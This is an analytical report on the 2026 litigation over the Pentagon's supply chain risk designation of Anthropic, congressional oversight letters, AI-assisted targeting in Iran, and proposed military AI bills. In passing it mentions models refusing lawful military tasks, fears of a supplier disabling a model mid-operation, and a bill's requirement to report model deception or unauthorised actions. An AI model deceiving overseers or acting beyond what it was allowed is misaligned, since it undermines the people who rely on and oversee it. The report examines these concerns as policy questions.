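The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, the three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war. MeriTalk reported that the order left contractors unable to use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, even though Lin had blocked the other designation.

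### Judge Lin's judgment

Lin decided the California case by summary judgment, without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered. At a hearing on July 30, she had said that the record had "gotten worse for the government," according to Fortune (2026). In her 59-page order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she gave Anthropic most of what it wanted.

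#### Retaliation

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but argued that Anthropic had only taken a bargaining position and had not engaged in speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had argued publicly about the limits of military AI, a matter of public concern, in an essay, a newspaper interview and his statement of February 26.

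She relied mostly on the government's words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press as one reason the risk had risen.

The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not shown this, because the Pentagon had tolerated the two usage limits for two years without treating them as a security risk. Lin also read the government's argument about secretly altered models as a concession that it would have punished Anthropic even if the company had signed the Pentagon's terms, which would mean that the refusal to sign could not explain the punishment.

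Hegseth's ultimatum fits this reasoning poorly. He threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's statement, and he demanded that Anthropic sign a contract, not that it stay silent. Lin correctly observed that nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, but by then the two sides were also deadlocked over the contract, so the timing fits either explanation. Her finding is more convincing for the broader orders. A disagreement over a Pentagon contract does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells to the Air Force could not do any business with Anthropic.

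Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that the government was not acting as a customer when it told private companies to shun Anthropic, and that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

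#### Notice and a chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment usually requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. Reputational damage alone does not trigger this protection, but Anthropic had also lost its right to compete for federal work. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before a hearing. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to install it, so there was time for a hearing about any danger hidden in a future model. An earlier hearing might also have changed the outcome, because Michael had relied on a mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and the company could have corrected him.

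She drew on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The court required the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and hear the company's reply before applying the label, unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

#### The statute and the Pentagon's reasons

Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at covert acts such as hacking or hidden code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A supplier that openly insists on a contract term does not fit that description. Lin wrote that if stubbornness or probing questions could make a company an adversary, the law's limits on the secretary would be meaningless.

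The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees lacked the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company he was assessing. He explained that his office had taken over this work for AI in a reorganisation, but the department had not changed the regulation.

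Lin also found the decision "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for one that lacks a rational explanation. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. Lin concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext.

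Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commercial activity with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order, and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin held that a cabinet secretary's public order, "effective immediately", was a final decision that a court could review, even though he issued it on social media.

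#### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. It had cited several procurement statutes only in passing, and an allegation that a president has exceeded his authority under a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim.

Anthropic also lost part of its claim that civilian agencies had imposed unauthorised sanctions. Lin ruled against eight agencies on this claim, including the Treasury and the State Department, but found that five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps. Those five still lost on the free speech and due process claims. Four more bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, won on every claim because Anthropic had no evidence that they took part.

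Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive, and granted a permanent injunction against carrying out the orders. She refused to delay her ruling for seven days, as the government had requested, because the government had been under her temporary order for five months without identifying any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was applying a more broadly worded statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law if it could "manipulate" how a product is built or behaves and thereby "deny" the customer a function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and will not do each time it trains a new version, so a future version might refuse a lawful military task. On Katsas's reading, that is a covered risk even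 if the company acts openly and for good reasons, since he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the Pentagon would need new versions and could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". His reply answers the point that Lin found decisive against Michael's memorandum, because a supplier that cannot access the current model still trains the next one. But it does not explain why Anthropic is riskier than its competitors. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas had said at oral argument in May that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", but both remarks apply to any large language model.

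The majority found no retaliation. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety is protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term", not for its views on regulation. Under this reasoning, a company may criticise the Pentagon freely, but the First Amendment does not protect it from exclusion if it refuses a term the department considers essential.

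Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had claimed urgency to avoid giving advance notice. The court held that any error was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had denied reconsideration on June 3. The court reasoned that because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", an earlier one would presumably have failed too.

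This is the weakest part of the ruling as Bot Mutiny describes it. Anthropic made its challenge to Hegseth after he had announced that his decision was final, so its loss in June is weak evidence of what a hearing in February would have achieved. In the majority's favor, Hegseth had the company's technical evidence by June and still did not change his mind.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, voted with her colleagues in April against suspending the designation. By May she was calling it "a spectacular overreach", and she told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

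Henderson based her dissent on the meaning of "manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it, so she took "manipulate" to mean intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

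Each reading has some support in the text. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary", and "manipulate" where it has "subvert", which suggests that it wanted a broader law. But "any person" defines only who may pose the risk, not what that person must do. Those words still broaden the law under Henderson's reading, because a disgruntled American engineer can sabotage software as easily as a foreign spy. The weakness of the majority's reading is that the words about sabotage and malice add almost nothing if every design choice that limits a product counts as manipulation.

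### Where the courts disagree

The two courts do not formally conflict over the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the 2010 law. But the courts disagree about the Constitution, although both considered the same negotiations and the same memorandum by Michael.

Lin and Katsas disagree most sharply over why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed its actions to Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas attributed them to the company's refusal to sign. Part of the difference comes from what each court reviewed. Lin reviewed a package that included a government-wide ban and an illegal boycott. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a dispute over contract terms explains much better than it explains the broader package. But Lin also found retaliation in the narrower designation of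 March 3, so the scope of the orders does not fully explain the disagreement.

The government's arguments are also hard to reconcile. In Washington it won on the basis that Anthropic had refused an essential term, but in California its lawyers said that the risk would exist regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. A defender could reply that the refusal destroyed the Pentagon's trust and that no signed agreement could then restore it. But Michael tried to close a deal the day after the designation, which makes that hard to believe.

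Lin saw no urgency that excused acting without first giving Anthropic notice, while the D.C. Circuit majority held that the need to move quickly justified hearing from the company afterwards. The country was at war with Iran, which supports the majority's view, but the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and took longer than that, which supports Lin's.

The courts also differed over less intrusive measures, which both laws mention. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, and that regulations already restrict the use of debarred companies as subcontractors, except for off-the-shelf products. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining how each contractor used Claude. This reason is administratively sensible, but it would apply to almost any large supplier, so it leaves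 the requirement on less intrusive measures with little force.

The rulings leave the Pentagon free to do most of what it wanted. It can stop buying from Anthropic, remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Claude in their Pentagon work. But it cannot rely on the 2010 law or enforce Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Civilian agencies cannot carry out Trump's order, but they can choose another company's model for ordinary reasons.

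### The evidence of financial harm

Besides forecasting several billion dollars in lost revenue for 2026, Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of orders would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about the relationship. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defense agency. Trade associations for government contractors described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships across the industry.

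The government replied that Anthropic was thriving, citing reports from April and June of rising revenue. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction had been in force since March. That is reasonable, but it also means nobody has observed the full effect of the orders, which were in force together for less than a month. The estimate of several billion dollars is Anthropic's own forecast, made in its lawsuit, though the government offered no evidence against it.

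Anthropic presented evidence to the D.C. Circuit of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but the judges called the risk "relatively contained". They were considering one designation, after Lin had blocked the rest, so the two courts' descriptions of the harm differ less than they seem to. The surviving designation does not stop banks or hospitals from buying Claude, and those sales matter far more to Anthropic than sales to the Pentagon.

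### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or all of the court's active judges (en banc). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that it conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own decisions and Lin's judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials filed in support a week later.

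A majority of the active judges must vote for an en banc rehearing, and appeals courts rarely grant one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, nevertheless thought a rehearing likely in this case, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20. If the judges granted it, they would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless they also suspended it.

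The California case is at an earlier stage. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for emergency relief. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear from public reports whether the government has also appealed the August judgment, which it would ordinarily have had 60 days to do. Neither appeals court has to follow the other, so only the Supreme Court could settle the constitutional questions for both.

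### What a supplier risks by refusing a term

Both courts agree that the Pentagon may stop buying a program if the company that sells it refuses to remove a restriction. For example, the Pentagon could stop buying a program that sorts intelligence reports if the company designed it to reject searches for named Americans and refused a request to change that.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may also be able to declare the company a supply chain risk because the company designed its product to deny a function the customer wants, whatever its motives. If the secretary claims urgency, he can act first and hear objections later. Other contractors would then have to stop using the product in their Pentagon work. The company could petition only the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic waited more than six months for a ruling there, even on an accelerated schedule, and the designation remained in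 force throughout.

The secretary would still have to make the required findings, and a court could reject them if the record did not support them. The law applies only to information technology, so suppliers of other goods, such as boots, do not face this risk when they negotiate. The company could probably keep its commercial customers, because the government has conceded that it had no legal basis for a general boycott. But Lin warned that the Pentagon could achieve something similar by quietly declining to hire firms that ignored its wishes.

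The majority's reasoning could cover an AI lab's technical controls as well as its contract terms. OpenAI claims control over its safety stack. Under the majority's definition, that looks at least as much like a power to "deny" a function as anything Anthropic had, since Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were only contractual. OpenAI has accepted "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon has no reason now to invoke the law against it. But if the two ever disagreed about a blocked request, the Pentagon could threaten to invoke the law as well as end the contract. Henderson predicted that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face this pressure: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

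Anthropic could afford to refuse and then litigate because most of its customers are outside government. A smaller company that depended on defense contractors would probably have to give in or go out of business before a court ruled.

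## What has Congress investigated?

Members of Congress have looked into the labs' military work mainly by writing letters. They sent at least two about AI contracts in 2025 and at least twelve about military AI between February and July 2026, and got few public answers. No committee is publicly known to have opened a formal investigation or issued a subpoena, although 25 senators asked for an investigation after a missile strike on a school in Iran.

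### From Google to Grok

Members of Congress first complained that a company was doing too little for the military. In June 2018, after Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, Senators Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio and three House members wrote to the company. They objected that it was turning away the American military while keeping a partnership with Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. Four of the five members were Republicans.

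In 2025 most of the questions came from Warren and were about who was getting the contracts. On July 2, twelve days before the Pentagon announced its awards to the four labs, she urged Hegseth to make AI companies compete for contracts so that the department would not become locked in to one vendor, according to the investors' site Stocktwits (Gill, 2025).

Senator Warren wrote again on September 10, this time about xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, had recently produced antisemitic posts. She was also worried about misinformation, xAI's access to sensitive government data, and whether Elon Musk had profited improperly from his time in government, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). She sent Hegseth dozens of questions and asked for answers by September 24, FedScoop reported.

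The Pentagon is not known to have published a reply, and in February 2026 it agreed to put Grok on classified networks. Warren objected in a March letter released by her office, writing that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google searches the year before. She asked for the agreement, the department's communications with xAI, and an account of the protections against leaks and cyberattacks by March 30. In July she was still asking how xAI's February terms differed from those of other suppliers, so she had evidently not received the agreement.

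### The response to the ultimatum

Many more members of Congress, including at least one Republican critic, got involved after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, called the public quarrel "sophomoric," according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026), and said Congress should weigh in if the technology could lead to mass surveillance. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, accused the Pentagon of trying to break a contract it had signed. Elissa Slotkin, also a Michigan Democrat, partly blamed Congress because it had set no clear limits on AI in lethal weapons.

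Senator Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, was closer to the Pentagon's position. He expected a settlement, but said that if Anthropic did not want to go along, "there are other sources". That supports buying from another company, which both courts later agreed the Pentagon could do, but Wicker did not argue in those remarks for declaring Anthropic a security risk. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, urged Republicans who believe in free enterprise to speak out, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). A staff member said the House Armed Services Committee was following the dispute but had not taken a position.

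Hegseth received two letters from Democrats in Congress on the day of the deadline. In one, Senators Ed Markey and Chris Van Hollen urged him to drop his threats and negotiate in good faith with all the department's AI contractors, according to the Office of Senator Markey. In the other, Whitesides (2026), a House member from California, warned that the ultimatum would discourage companies from working with the military and bypass congressional oversight. Hegseth announced the designation that afternoon.

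After the designation took effect, members of Congress asked for evidence. On March 23, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth what specific threat justified it, which less intrusive measures he had considered, and whether the military had used Claude in Iran a day after he announced the designation. She also requested any documents the Pentagon had prepared on using the Defense Production Act against an AI company, and the contract language it had offered to Anthropic and OpenAI.

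Some of the answers came out in Anthropic's lawsuit. Judge Lin's court obtained Michael's memorandum and his emails with Amodei, and found no sign that anyone had considered a less intrusive measure. The Intercept also got its contract documents by suing. So far, lawsuits have revealed more about these contracts than letters from Congress have.

#### Questions for the companies

Warren wrote to Altman the same day she wrote to Hegseth. She asked for the signed contract and raised weak points in the published parts. She asked whether OpenAI would count it as "deliberate" surveillance if the military collected data on Americans incidentally, stored it and searched it later. She also asked whether the Pentagon could use the models to support immigration enforcement, how much OpenAI's cleared staff could see of the military's requests, and whether the company's safety researchers could stop a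 use or would only learn of it afterwards. OpenAI published its general principles for national security work in July, but it has not released the full contract.

Two days later, six Democratic senators led by Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wrote to OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. In the letters, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), they said they supported bringing new technology into the military. They asked whether the companies had trained or tested models for bulk surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. They also asked whether each company's usage policy gave it any power to "second-guess" or impede military decisions, which was the Pentagon's main accusation against Anthropic.

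The senators also asked about the engineers whom companies send to work with the military. An engineer with a security clearance may see misuse but may not be allowed to tell company executives who lack clearance. The senators asked how such a warning would reach the executives, when the company would tell Congress, and whether its contract prevented it from doing so. They asked for answers by April 3. No company is known to have published its answers, but some may have replied privately, since the senators had offered to receive classified details by courier.

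On July 6 Warren wrote to Hegseth again, and to the chief executives of seven of the companies on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to MeriTalk. She asked about the contract terms, how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models, and whether it had failed to reach agreement with any other lab. She also asked whether any official had discussed the award to the start-up Reflection with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, but did not claim that anyone had. Warren complained of the Pentagon's "continued refusal" to answer Congress.

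### AI in Venezuela and Iran

Little is established about AI's role in the Venezuelan raid that captured Maduro. News organisations reported in early 2026 that Claude had helped in the operation, and Fox News' *Pentagon audit* carried a headline about one such report. Michael has described how Anthropic's question about the raid alarmed him, which supports the basic claim. But no official is known to have said publicly what Claude did. It could have summarised intelligence, helped to plan the route or done something more routine.

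The evidence on Iran is much better, because officials have boasted about it. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the Maven Smart System and a second platform that supplies it with data had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. He said the two systems had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". He noted that analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan had searched drone footage by hand.

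Stanley did not name Claude or any other lab's model in his statement. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, writes that Maven includes Claude and that the military was reportedly using AI to suggest hundreds of targets, locate them, rank them and assess whether attacking them would be legal. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* also attributes a role to Grok, but the outlet is minor and better-documented accounts focus on Claude. Maven also uses older kinds of AI, such as software that recognises objects in images, so nobody outside the military can tell how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on a language model.

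#### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said it killed at least 168 people, most of them children; some reports put the number at 175 or more. The school stood beside an Iranian naval base, but satellite images showed that a wall had separated the two since at least 2016. According to press accounts, the military's preliminary inquiry found that American forces were responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data. The National (2026) reported in mid-March that Trump had repeatedly said he had seen nothing to confirm American responsibility.

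Democrats in both chambers asked about AI within two weeks. Forty-six of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus asked in a letter (Office of Senator Peters, 2026) whether the military had used AI tools to plan or carry out the strike, and requested a copy of the procedures troops follow to verify a target suggested by AI. The next day, 120 House Democrats, in a letter led by Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked.

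Twenty-five senators asked Wicker on March 27 for a bipartisan committee investigation ending in a report and a public hearing. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Warnock (2026), again raised the role of AI. Unlike the other letters, it went to someone who could start a formal investigation, but there is no public sign that Wicker did so.

Nobody has shown publicly that AI picked the school. Old data can explain the error without AI, since a human analyst using the same records could have made the same mistake. AI could more plausibly have contributed by speeding up the process. If software moves a bad record from a database to a strike list in seconds, people have less time to notice that the building is now a school.

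### What the military says about human decisions

The military says publicly that people make every decision to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operations in Iran, said in March that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He acknowledged using AI tools but did not name them. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to the Morung Express article *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

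Early in the war, House Armed Services Committee chairman Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that Congress did not have a detailed enough view to know whether a person approved every strike. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he added. Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, wanted classified briefings. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the committee, was confident that a human was always in the loop, but by Rogers's account Congress lacked the information to check.

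At a public hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) on April 30, Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, said she had yet to hear Hegseth rule out letting AI make the final choice of targets, even for nuclear weapons. Hegseth responded after the next senator, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether the military had the resources it needed to avoid hitting civilians. He dismissed the suggestion that AI was running targeting as "a classic Anthropic talking point" and said that a human was in the loop, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

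Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, then asked Hegseth to confirm that this would always be the case. He first attacked Anthropic, comparing its terms to an aircraft maker telling the military whom it could shoot at, and called the company's leader an "ideological lunatic". When Rosen persisted, he said that "humans make decisions". Wicker tried to help by suggesting that the answer was yes, but Hegseth replied, "The answer is we follow the law, absolutely." He eventually told Rosen that AI "is not making lethal decisions".

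Rosen got a clear statement about the present but no clear promise about the future. A commitment to follow the law would not guarantee that a person approves each strike, because neither statute nor Directive 3000.09 requires it.

"In the loop" is also vague. It could describe an officer who studies the evidence on one building for an hour, or one who approves a list of fifty. The 46 senators pointed out that the US had reported striking over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every minute and a half. That pace does not prove that reviews were careless, because many teams were working at once and had probably chosen some of the targets weeks before. The time reviewers spend on each target and how often they reject one would be better evidence, but the Pentagon has published neither figure.

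Slotkin asked Emil Michael a broader question when he appeared before a Senate subcommittee on May 19: how could the country keep its values and still beat China, whose military accepts fewer limits on AI? Michael talked about chips, electricity and the theft of American technology, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), but did not say which limits he would keep. Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chaired the hearing, asked whether the Pentagon was using the frontier labs as fully as possible.

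### Has attention grown?

Letters are the easiest form of congressional scrutiny to count. The table lists those from 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 in which members asked about the Pentagon's AI contracts, its treatment of Anthropic, or AI in weapons and targeting. Identical letters to several companies count as one.

| Date | Signers | Recipient | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2, 2025 | Warren | Hegseth | Competition for AI contracts |
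| September 10, 2025 | Warren | Hegseth | xAI's contract |
| February 27, 2026 | Markey, Van Hollen | Hegseth | Threats against Anthropic |
| February 27, 2026 | Whitesides | Hegseth | Threats against Anthropic |
| March 11, 2026 | 46 senators | Hegseth | School strike and AI targeting |
| March 12, 2026 | 120 House members | Hegseth | School strike and AI targeting |
| Mid-March 2026 | Warren | Hegseth | Grok on classified networks |
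| March 23, 2026 | Warren | Hegseth | Designation of Anthropic |
| March 23, 2026 | Warren | OpenAI | Contract terms |
| March 25, 2026 | Six senators | Six companies | Safeguards and reporting of misuse |
| March 27, 2026 | 25 senators | Wicker | Investigation of the school strike |
| June 2026 | Gallego | Hegseth | Revision of Directive 3000.09 |
| July 6, 2026 | Warren | Hegseth | Classified-network contracts |
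| July 6, 2026 | Warren | Seven companies | Classified-network contracts |

The number of letters rose from two in 2025 to twelve in 2026. The list surely misses some letters in both years, but the increase is too large for a few omissions to erase. Without the three letters about the school, which members would probably have sent whether or not AI was involved, the 2026 total is still nine. Interest also spread beyond Warren, who wrote both of the 2025 letters but only five of the twelve in 2026. However, seven of the twelve date from March alone, so the increase reflects sudden alarm more than regular oversight.

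Hearings are a poorer measure, because the armed services committees question defense officials every spring anyway. Members raised military AI in at least five hearings between March and May 2026. At one of them, Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House subcommittee on military technology, said that having such conversations once a year "seems inadequate" (Khanna (2026), in *Ranking Member Khanna Opening Remarks*). Some oversight also takes place in private. Senators met Hegseth in a closed session before the April 30 hearing, and Slotkin has mentioned a classified briefing on the AI race with China.

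The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* in April 2026 at the request of members of Congress, but the report covers how federal agencies in general buy AI. No public audit of the labs' military contracts is known. The 46 senators sent a copy of their letter to the Pentagon's inspector general. In a later letter on civilian casualties, ten Democrats asked Hegseth why the department had not cooperated with an inquiry by the inspector general, according to ProPublica.

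Every known signer of the 2026 letters was a Democrat or an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. Republicans controlled both chambers and therefore chaired the committees, which probably explains why so much of this scrutiny took the form of letters that Hegseth could ignore.

Republicans have been more willing to act on whether military AI works properly than on how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and George Whitesides, sponsored a program to report AI failures inside the Pentagon. The House included it in the NDAA it passed in July, according to the Office of Representative Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026).

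## What has Congress tried to write into law?

Members of Congress introduced at least six bills on military AI in 2026, and none had become law by December 8. A bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons got furthest. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The draft would write much of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, into law and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The House and Senate have since negotiated a compromise bill, but neither had voted on it when the House committee released the text on December 8.

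A statute would affect the labs' contracts as well as the Pentagon's rules. If Congress banned a use of AI, every contract that permits "any lawful use" would stop permitting it, with no need to renegotiate. Congress could therefore bind the military to Anthropic's two limits by writing them into law.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 did little to restrict how the military uses AI. *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA*, from the Institute for Law & AI, highlights provisions that include a framework for assessing AI models, security requirements for the AI that the Pentagon buys, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. These provisions deal mainly with how the Pentagon tests, buys and approves AI. Several of the 2026 bills went further by proposing to ban specific military uses of AI.

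### Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) on June 2. Under her bill the Pentagon could not develop, buy, field or use an autonomous weapon unless it fell under an exception. The exceptions are:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle under an operator's supervision, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, and that fire only at equipment
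- the interception of surface-to-air missiles
- non-lethal, non-kinetic measures against equipment, such as jamming

Directive 3000.09 also exempts most of these weapons from senior review. Gillibrand's proposal would make these weapons the only ones the military may have without asking Congress. The defense secretary would still have to certify that each had passed legal review and realistic testing, and notify Congress 30 days before fielding it.

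Under the directive, the Pentagon can field, for example, a drone that patrols a ten-kilometre square for an hour and attacks any tank it finds there, once senior officials have approved it twice. Under Gillibrand's bill, the secretary would have to ask the armed services committees for permission and explain in a classified annex why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution approving that particular weapon. The committees would have 20 days to consider the resolution. The Senate could not amend it and could debate it for no more than ten hours, which would prevent a filibuster. The permission would lapse after three years.

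The resolution itself would have to name the weapon and its mission, which is awkward if the Pentagon wants to keep the weapon secret. Congress already votes on money for named weapons every year, but it handles the secret ones in classified annexes.

#### Software that recommends targets

The bill also covers software that doesn't fire weapons. The Pentagon would have to classify AI as "high-consequence" if it supports lethal targeting, including by merging intelligence or recommending targets. The bill would therefore apply to a language model that ranks targets for an analyst, which Directive 3000.09 may not cover.

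Before such a system went into operation, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or an official of at least undersecretary rank would have to confirm in writing that it had gone through testing and legal review and kept logs good enough for a later investigation. The Pentagon would also have to identify the people accountable for the system, who would need to be trained in how it fails and be able in practice to switch it off. The armed services committees would normally get 15 days' notice of each new category of use, but in extraordinary circumstances the secretary could tell them up to 48 hours afterwards.

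If this bill had been in force, the senators who asked whether AI had helped plan the strike on the school in Minab could have questioned a named official and requested a log. The Pentagon would have had to keep those records, though its answer might still have been secret.

#### Surveillance

Gillibrand's limits on surveillance address the gap for bought data. The Pentagon could not use AI to analyse information about a US person in the United States, whatever its source, to match that person's identity across datasets, track them, map their routines or contacts, give them a risk score, or build a file on them. The analysts in the earlier example, who asked a model to profile the owners of two million phones, would break several of these rules.

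There are exceptions for cybersecurity, for people who have given informed consent, and for counterintelligence or the protection of forces. The last exception requires a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the Pentagon's people, facilities or operations. A general suspicion that spies visit a foreign consulate would not be enough for analysts to profile everyone who had gone there.

The bill's wording leaves some gaps. The last item on the list forbids using AI to select a person for investigation or other official attention, unless federal law expressly authorises it and the Pentagon has documented a lawful reason. As written, that exception applies only to the last item, but a government lawyer might argue that it applies to the whole list, which would make the ban much weaker. A separate clause on commercially available data applies only when the "primary purpose" is to get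 around existing legal protections, and purpose is hard to prove. The bill also leaves out Americans abroad.

#### Nuclear weapons and contractors

The bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to choose targets for a nuclear weapon, or to launch or detonate one. But it also lists those uses among the high-consequence applications that a senior official may approve. The ban would presumably prevail, though the sponsors would need to resolve the contradiction before anyone relied on the bill.

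Companies that supply frontier models would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about the theft of a model's weights, foreign spying, tampering with training data or a compromise of their own suppliers. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model, such as deception or unauthorised actions. The Pentagon would have to add these terms to existing contracts within 90 days and tell the armed services committees about each incident within a week of learning of it.

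The bill does not restrict supply chain risk designations or protect a company that insists on its own usage policy. Gillibrand would have written versions of Anthropic's two limits into law. Her limit on weapons was stricter than Anthropic's, since the company does not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Anthropic would still have had to fight its designation in court.

### The competing bills

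Among other Democrats, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wrote a proposal together, and Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each introduced their own. Reed and Coons followed with a bill on June 8. The committee text based on their bill is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, according to the Arms Control Association.

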